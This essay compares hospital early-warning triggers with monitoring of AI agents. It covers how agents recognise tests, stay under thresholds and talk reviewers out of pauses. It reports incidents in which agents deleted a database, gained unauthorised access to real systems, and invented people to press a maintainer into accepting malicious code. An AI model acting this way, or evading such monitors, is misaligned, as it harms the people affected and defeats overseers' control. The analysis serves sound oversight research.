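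Someone can also audit cases that fell just below the threshold, but checking outcomes alone reveals little. Suppose nurses in Birmingham had recorded one in five scores of 5 as a 4. Scores of 5 would have fallen from 6,541 to 5,233, but deaths and intensive-care admissions after a score of 4 would have risen only from about 50 to 60, which could easily be chance. Having a second nurse repeat some of the measurements would be much more informative. For agents, the equivalent is to read the full logs of runs that set off no alarm. If 5% of those runs contain something the trigger should have caught, a thorough reviewer who reads 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one.

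With random checks, no one can be sure that an action just below the threshold will escape review, but the checks catch few individual cases. If a reviewer checks 2% of unflagged actions, any one bad action has a 98% chance of being missed, while the chance of catching at least one of 100 such actions is 87%. Random checks therefore work better on people, who can lose their jobs over a habit, than on an agent that can cause a disaster with one action.

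Tests work less well when the agent recognises them. Højmark and colleagues found cases where models identified a stated grader preference as a trap and chose what they thought the evaluators wanted to see. Unannounced checks on an agent's ordinary work are harder to recognise than invented scenarios.

Developers can similarly fool themselves by adjusting a trigger until it passes a familiar test. Apollo Research prevented this when it tested Claude Code's classifier by withholding a set of attacks from Anthropic. After Anthropic's changes, the classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. These results are much better evidence of real improvement than a higher score on attacks Anthropic had already studied.

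Keeping the trigger out of training preserves its value as a warning, and Google cites its accidental run to explain why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning. But developers can let a trigger back into training indirectly. If they train ten versions of an agent and release the one with the fewest alarms, they may have selected the version best at avoiding the trigger. Training on documents that describe the trigger could also have an effect, since the o3 experiment changed models' behaviour just by training them on text about what a grader rewards. That experiment used a very large number of documents, so one public manual describing a trigger would probably matter much less.

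### Is judgment harder to game?

A person's judgment in the moment is harder for an agent or a colleague to game than a fixed trigger, because there is no published threshold to stay just under. A reviewer may also notice that the same engineer's requests always fall just under the spending limit, a pattern that a rule checking one request at a time would miss.

This advantage depends on the reviewer being attentive and hard to predict. Someone who approves nearly everything is more predictable than most rules. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent trained on people's approvals can learn to please them. A rule can be unpredictable too if it sends a random sample of actions for review.

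Reviewers who rely on judgment can also be talked out of a pause. A fixed trigger on payments above a set sum stops the agent however good its explanation is, but a tired reviewer may accept a plausible story about why this payment is an exception. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier for this reason. A human reviewer could look at the proposed action and its likely effects before reading the agent's account of them.

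Withholding an agent's explanations can cause a reviewer to miss a real exception that the agent was the first to detect. Persuasion does the most damage when the reviewer can cancel a pause that a rule requires. If reviewers can only add pauses, a persuasive agent may talk them out of an extra one, but the required pauses still happen.

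## What catches trouble that matches no trigger?

A trigger can miss trouble even when nobody is gaming it. Patients can deteriorate without meeting any calling criterion, and an AI agent can cause a kind of damage that nobody thought to list. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the second problem is built into agents. People want agents to work out their own steps, so nobody can list every possible sequence of actions, or every failure, beforehand.

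### How often there is no warning

In the MERIT trial, staff had recorded a calling criterion beforehand for only 30% of cardiac arrests and about half of the other serious events. Other sources report warning signs more often. *Efficacy of a Rapid Response Team* mentions a pilot study of patients who had an unexpected arrest or went to intensive care. Of these, 76% had shown trouble with their airway, breathing or circulation for at least an hour beforehand, so about a quarter had not. Al-Qahtani and Al-Dorzi (2010), in *Rapid response systems in acute hospital care*, write that warning signs precede almost all critical events by an average of six to eight hours.

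These figures measure different things. MERIT counted only recorded criteria, most of them extreme values, while Al-Qahtani and Al-Dorzi include any change in vital signs, breathlessness or a change in consciousness. Many patients probably show some sign before they collapse, but not always one that would set off a strict trigger.

A patient may meet no recorded criterion because nothing was abnormal, because nobody measured the abnormal sign, or because the criteria didn't cover that sign. Each cause needs a different remedy.

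Better criteria won't help when a patient shows nothing abnormal before a cardiac arrest. A sudden rhythm disturbance, for example, can stop the heart, and the hospital can only respond quickly. Jung, Ko and colleagues (2022), in *Trends of in-hospital cardiac arrests in a single tertiary hospital*, therefore sorted ten years of ward arrests in Seoul into preventable, non-preventable and inevitable ones. They object that most studies of rapid response systems don't consider whether the arrest was predictable.

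If trouble matched no trigger because nobody took the reading, the remedy is to take it. Missing readings may be a common cause, since staff often leave out the breathing rate. MERIT's percentages can't show how common, because a missing reading and a normal one both count as "no criterion recorded".

Older patients illustrate the third cause. Suppose an 84-year-old man usually has a systolic blood pressure of 165. An infection brings it down to 115, but his pulse rises only to 88 and his temperature to 37.4 °C. All three readings score 0 on NEWS2. Maccauro, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues (2026), in *One Score Fits All?*, explain that long-standing high blood pressure can mask a dangerous drop, and that in older people the heart responds less to stress and fever is less likely. In one study they reviewed, the area under the curve for predicting death within 30 days was 0.88 for younger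 patients but 0.70 for frail patients over 75.

Hospitals could add the missing information to the score. Adding age and sex to NEWS raised the area under the curve for deaths in hospital from 0.82 to 0.89. But a patient's age doesn't change when he deteriorates, so it is more useful for predicting who is likely to die than for deciding when to call. Comparing patients' readings with their own normal ones should help with timing. One study tried this by counting a drop of more than 7 mmHg below the patient's usual blood pressure, but this improved NEWS2 only marginally.

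### Worry as a calling criterion

Hospitals handle trouble that matches no trigger mainly by letting staff call for help on their own judgment. In MERIT, for example, the "worried" criterion let staff call even when every reading was within limits. This discretion can cover signs that nobody has measured and signs that no list includes.

The CONCERN system infers nurses' worry from their record-keeping, but a hospital can also ask them directly. In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses on four Mayo Clinic units graded their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift, and again whenever it changed. A grade of 0 or 1 meant the nurse did not think the patient was deteriorating, and grades from 2 to 4 meant increasing worry. The nurses' forms covered 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift of about eight hours).

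Three reviewers examined each case in which a nurse gave a grade of 3 or 4, or gave a 2 and asked a doctor or other senior clinician to come. The reviewers did not know the grade. They counted a case as real if at least two thought the patient was deteriorating significantly and would have benefited from a doctor's bedside assessment. They confirmed 380 of the 492 cases, or 77%. They confirmed 68% of the cases from nurses with less than a year's experience and 79% of those from other nurses.

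The 112 unconfirmed cases amount to a light burden of about two a week on a full 25-bed ward. But the 77% figure depends on a generous definition of a real alarm. Only 2.6% of patients graded 3 or 4 went to intensive care within a day, although that was about 17 times the usual risk.

The nurses' worry grades predicted transfers to intensive care within 24 hours with an area under the curve of at least 0.92, which is higher than for most published early warning scores. Part of this accuracy may come from the nurses' actions. When their worry rose to 2 or more, they contacted a clinician in at least 93% of cases, and that call could lead to the transfer.

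Contacting someone did not guarantee a visit. When a nurse's worry reached the highest grade, the clinician came to the bedside only 43% of the time. A "worried" criterion that obliges someone to come would let the nurse require a visit, rather than only phone.

### When the family makes the call

Martha Mills died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after serious failings in her care, according to the BBC's *Martha's rule rolled out to all acute hospitals in England*. Her parents campaigned for a way to get an urgent second opinion. Under Martha's Rule, patients, families and staff in English hospitals can now ask a different team for a rapid review if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding. Staff should also ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse.

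People made more than 19,000 Martha's Rule calls between September 2024 and July 2026, including a record 1,678 in July, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). The latest detailed figures, in NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026), cover the first 13,481 calls. About a third (4,336) concerned acute deterioration. Of these, 574 led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist, and 1,930 led to another change in treatment.

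Staff calls were the most likely to involve acute deterioration, at 60%, compared with 29% of families' calls and 20% of patients'. But families called so much more often that they accounted for 65% of the deterioration calls. In March 2026, there was about one call for every 1,270 admissions in England, too few to overwhelm hospitals. Many of the calls that weren't about deterioration raised medication problems, delayed tests or poor communication, so they weren't necessarily wasted.

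Since June 2025, hospitals have also reported whether the patient's last early warning score before the call would have triggered a review.

| Deterioration calls with an earlier score | Score would have triggered a review | Score would not have |
|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | 439 | 1,816 |
| Led to a transfer | 21% | 14% |
| Led to another change in treatment | 62% | 55% |
| Led only to advice | 18% | 31% |

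In 81% of these calls, the score would not have triggered a review. The figure was still 77% when staff recorded a score at the review itself, so out-of-date readings don't seem to be the main reason. Most of these patients had a problem that the score's limits did not cover.

This doesn't mean that early warning scores miss 81% of deteriorating patients. People call when they think nobody is responding, and staff are more likely to have already responded to a patient with a high score. The 439 calls in the other column are also useful, because the family or a worried colleague backed up a trigger that had not brought adequate help.

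NHS England's *1000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) describes the transfers as potentially life-saving. There is no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of these patients would have got the same treatment a few hours later without the call. A three-year national study of the rule began in July 2026.

### Three incidents with agents

An agent incident can happen because no trigger existed, because a rule existed but nothing enforced it, or because somebody ignored an alarm. At PocketOS a rule existed, but only the model itself was applying it.

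Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a similar failure in the company's own cybersecurity tests, where Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems in four incidents. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Nothing stopped a run when this limit turned out to be absent.

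The third incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten of the runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those ten were among the 43 runs involving its model Claude Mythos 5.

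In the worst case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and it had not told the agent to avoid manipulating people. The missing trigger would not have been hard to imagine. AISI used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, but it had accepted open internet access in this one when models were weaker and did not reconsider soon enough.

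| Incident | Was there a trigger? | How people found out |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A written rule, which nothing enforced | The database was gone |
| Anthropic's tests | An intended limit on internet access, which nothing enforced | Searches of old transcripts |
| AISI's test | None on the run itself | A general network alert, up to three days after the behaviour began |

None of the three accounts describes a person seeing an alarm and dismissing it. Better-trained reviewers would have made little difference in these cases, because they were sent nothing to review.

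### Noticing what is unusual

AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The alert was a form of anomaly detection, which looks for departures from normal behaviour without a description of the danger. Within an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines.

But the alert depended on the agent's use of Tor to get around some restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the software project. If the agent had been able to create its false identities over an ordinary connection, the traffic might have attracted no attention.

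Anomaly detection works best where normal behaviour is narrow. A research system rarely has a good reason to use Tor, and an agent that only issues refunds has no reason to open a database. A general coding agent does something new in almost every session, so a detector would raise many alarms, most of them false. It would also miss damage that looks ordinary. Coding agents routinely delete things, so the PocketOS deletion might not have stood out, though the agent's use of a token from an unrelated file might have.

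### An open line for agents

Martha's Rule relies on families, who sit with one patient for hours and know what that patient is normally like. For an agent, the closest equivalent may be the people its actions affect. At AISI, someone publicly challenged the agent's code while it was still running, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment. But AISI learned of the incident from its own network. An agent that contacts outsiders could identify its operator and give an address for complaints, but an agent inventing false identities would probably leave that out. In that case, the websites it uses would need to be able to trace it.

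The harness could also adapt the daily question to patients by stopping at fixed points to ask the supervisor whether the agent is still doing what they wanted. It could ask the model an open question too. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI test in simulation and found that the model often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A separate question might therefore reveal a danger that the model doesn't take into account when it acts.

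Nobody has shown that this question would work as a safeguard. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated, and it could give the harness the same answer. Like other triggers, the question would lose its value if developers trained models on the answers.

### Why lists of triggers grow

After an incident, people naturally add a trigger for whatever happened, and this is often right. But almost nothing gives them a reason to remove one. A trigger that has never caught anything may be useless, or the danger it was meant to catch may not have come up yet, and whoever removes it will be blamed if it does.

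Suppose each trigger interrupts 0.5% of harmless runs, independently of the others. Ten triggers would then interrupt 5% of harmless runs, 50 would interrupt 22%, and 100 would interrupt 39%.

The later triggers also tend to catch less, because common failures usually happen first. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 runs, a trigger that always catches it produces about five false alarms for each real one. If the failure occurs once in 100,000 runs, the trigger produces about 500. Only the first trigger is worth having if a failure is as bad as having to do 20 reviews, but both are worth having if it is as bad as 900.

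A company should record how many real and false alarms each trigger produces, and remove or weaken the triggers that do more harm than good. NEWS2 did something similar when it kept the rule about a single extreme vital sign but made the required response less urgent.

Writing the new rule to cover more than the original incident also helps. A rule against Tor would catch an agent that repeated one detail of the AISI case. A limit on which outside sites an agent can reach is a single trigger that also covers false identities, malicious messages and methods that no one has thought of, though the approved list will leave out some useful sites. AISI (2026) has since strengthened its containment and monitoring on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model misbehaves.

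### Counting what the triggers missed

A company can calculate the share of its alarms that are real from the alarms alone. To find its triggers' sensitivity, it has to know what happened in the runs that raised no alarm. If $F$ flagged runs were truly bad, $N$ runs were not flagged, and a share $u$ of those were also bad, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{F}{F + uN}.$$

We can learn $u$ only by reading unflagged runs. The nurse-worry study has the same gap, because its reviewers saw only cases that a nurse had flagged, although Romero-Brufau and colleagues tracked arrests, team calls and transfers to intensive care for every patient. The 77% is compatible with the nurses having missed a deterioration in 0.1% of the roughly 30,700 other patient-shifts, which would mean they caught about 92% of deteriorations, or in 1%, which would mean they caught 55%.

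Suppose a company's triggers flag 200 of an agent's 10,000 runs, and 40 of the flagged runs are bad. A reviewer then reads a random sample of the other 9,800 and finds nothing wrong.

| Unflagged runs read | Bad runs that could still exist, with 95% confidence | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to 9,800 | Anywhere from 0.4% to 100% |
| 60 | Up to about 490 | At least 8% |
| 300 | Up to about 96 | At least 29% |
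| 3,000 | Up to about 8 | At least 83% |

Sixty clean runs would rule out a trigger that misses trouble constantly, but they provide little evidence about rare failures. Few companies could have people read 3,000 long logs carefully, so most companies will probably use models for most of the reading.

Anthropic did this with about 141,000 transcripts, and its first scan found three of its four incidents. It missed the fourth, which happened in January, because the search had left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August 2026 while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Reviewers can't find a bad run if its transcript is left out of the search, so a company needs a complete list of its runs before it draws a sample.

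Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Such a search is far better than random reading for finding incidents of that kind. Even if 3,000 transcripts drawn at random from the other 472 million were all clean, as many as 472,000 bad ones could remain. But the first stage was itself a trigger, and it would miss harm that left no sign of internet access. A small random sample of the transcripts it excluded would at least show whether some other kind of trouble was common.

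The reviewer's accuracy matters too. If a reviewer notices only half of the bad runs, reading 300 clean runs guarantees a sensitivity of only 17% instead of 29%. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications like Mythos 5's could make monitoring harder, since a reviewer who believes the claim that the targets were simulated may mark a real attack as harmless.
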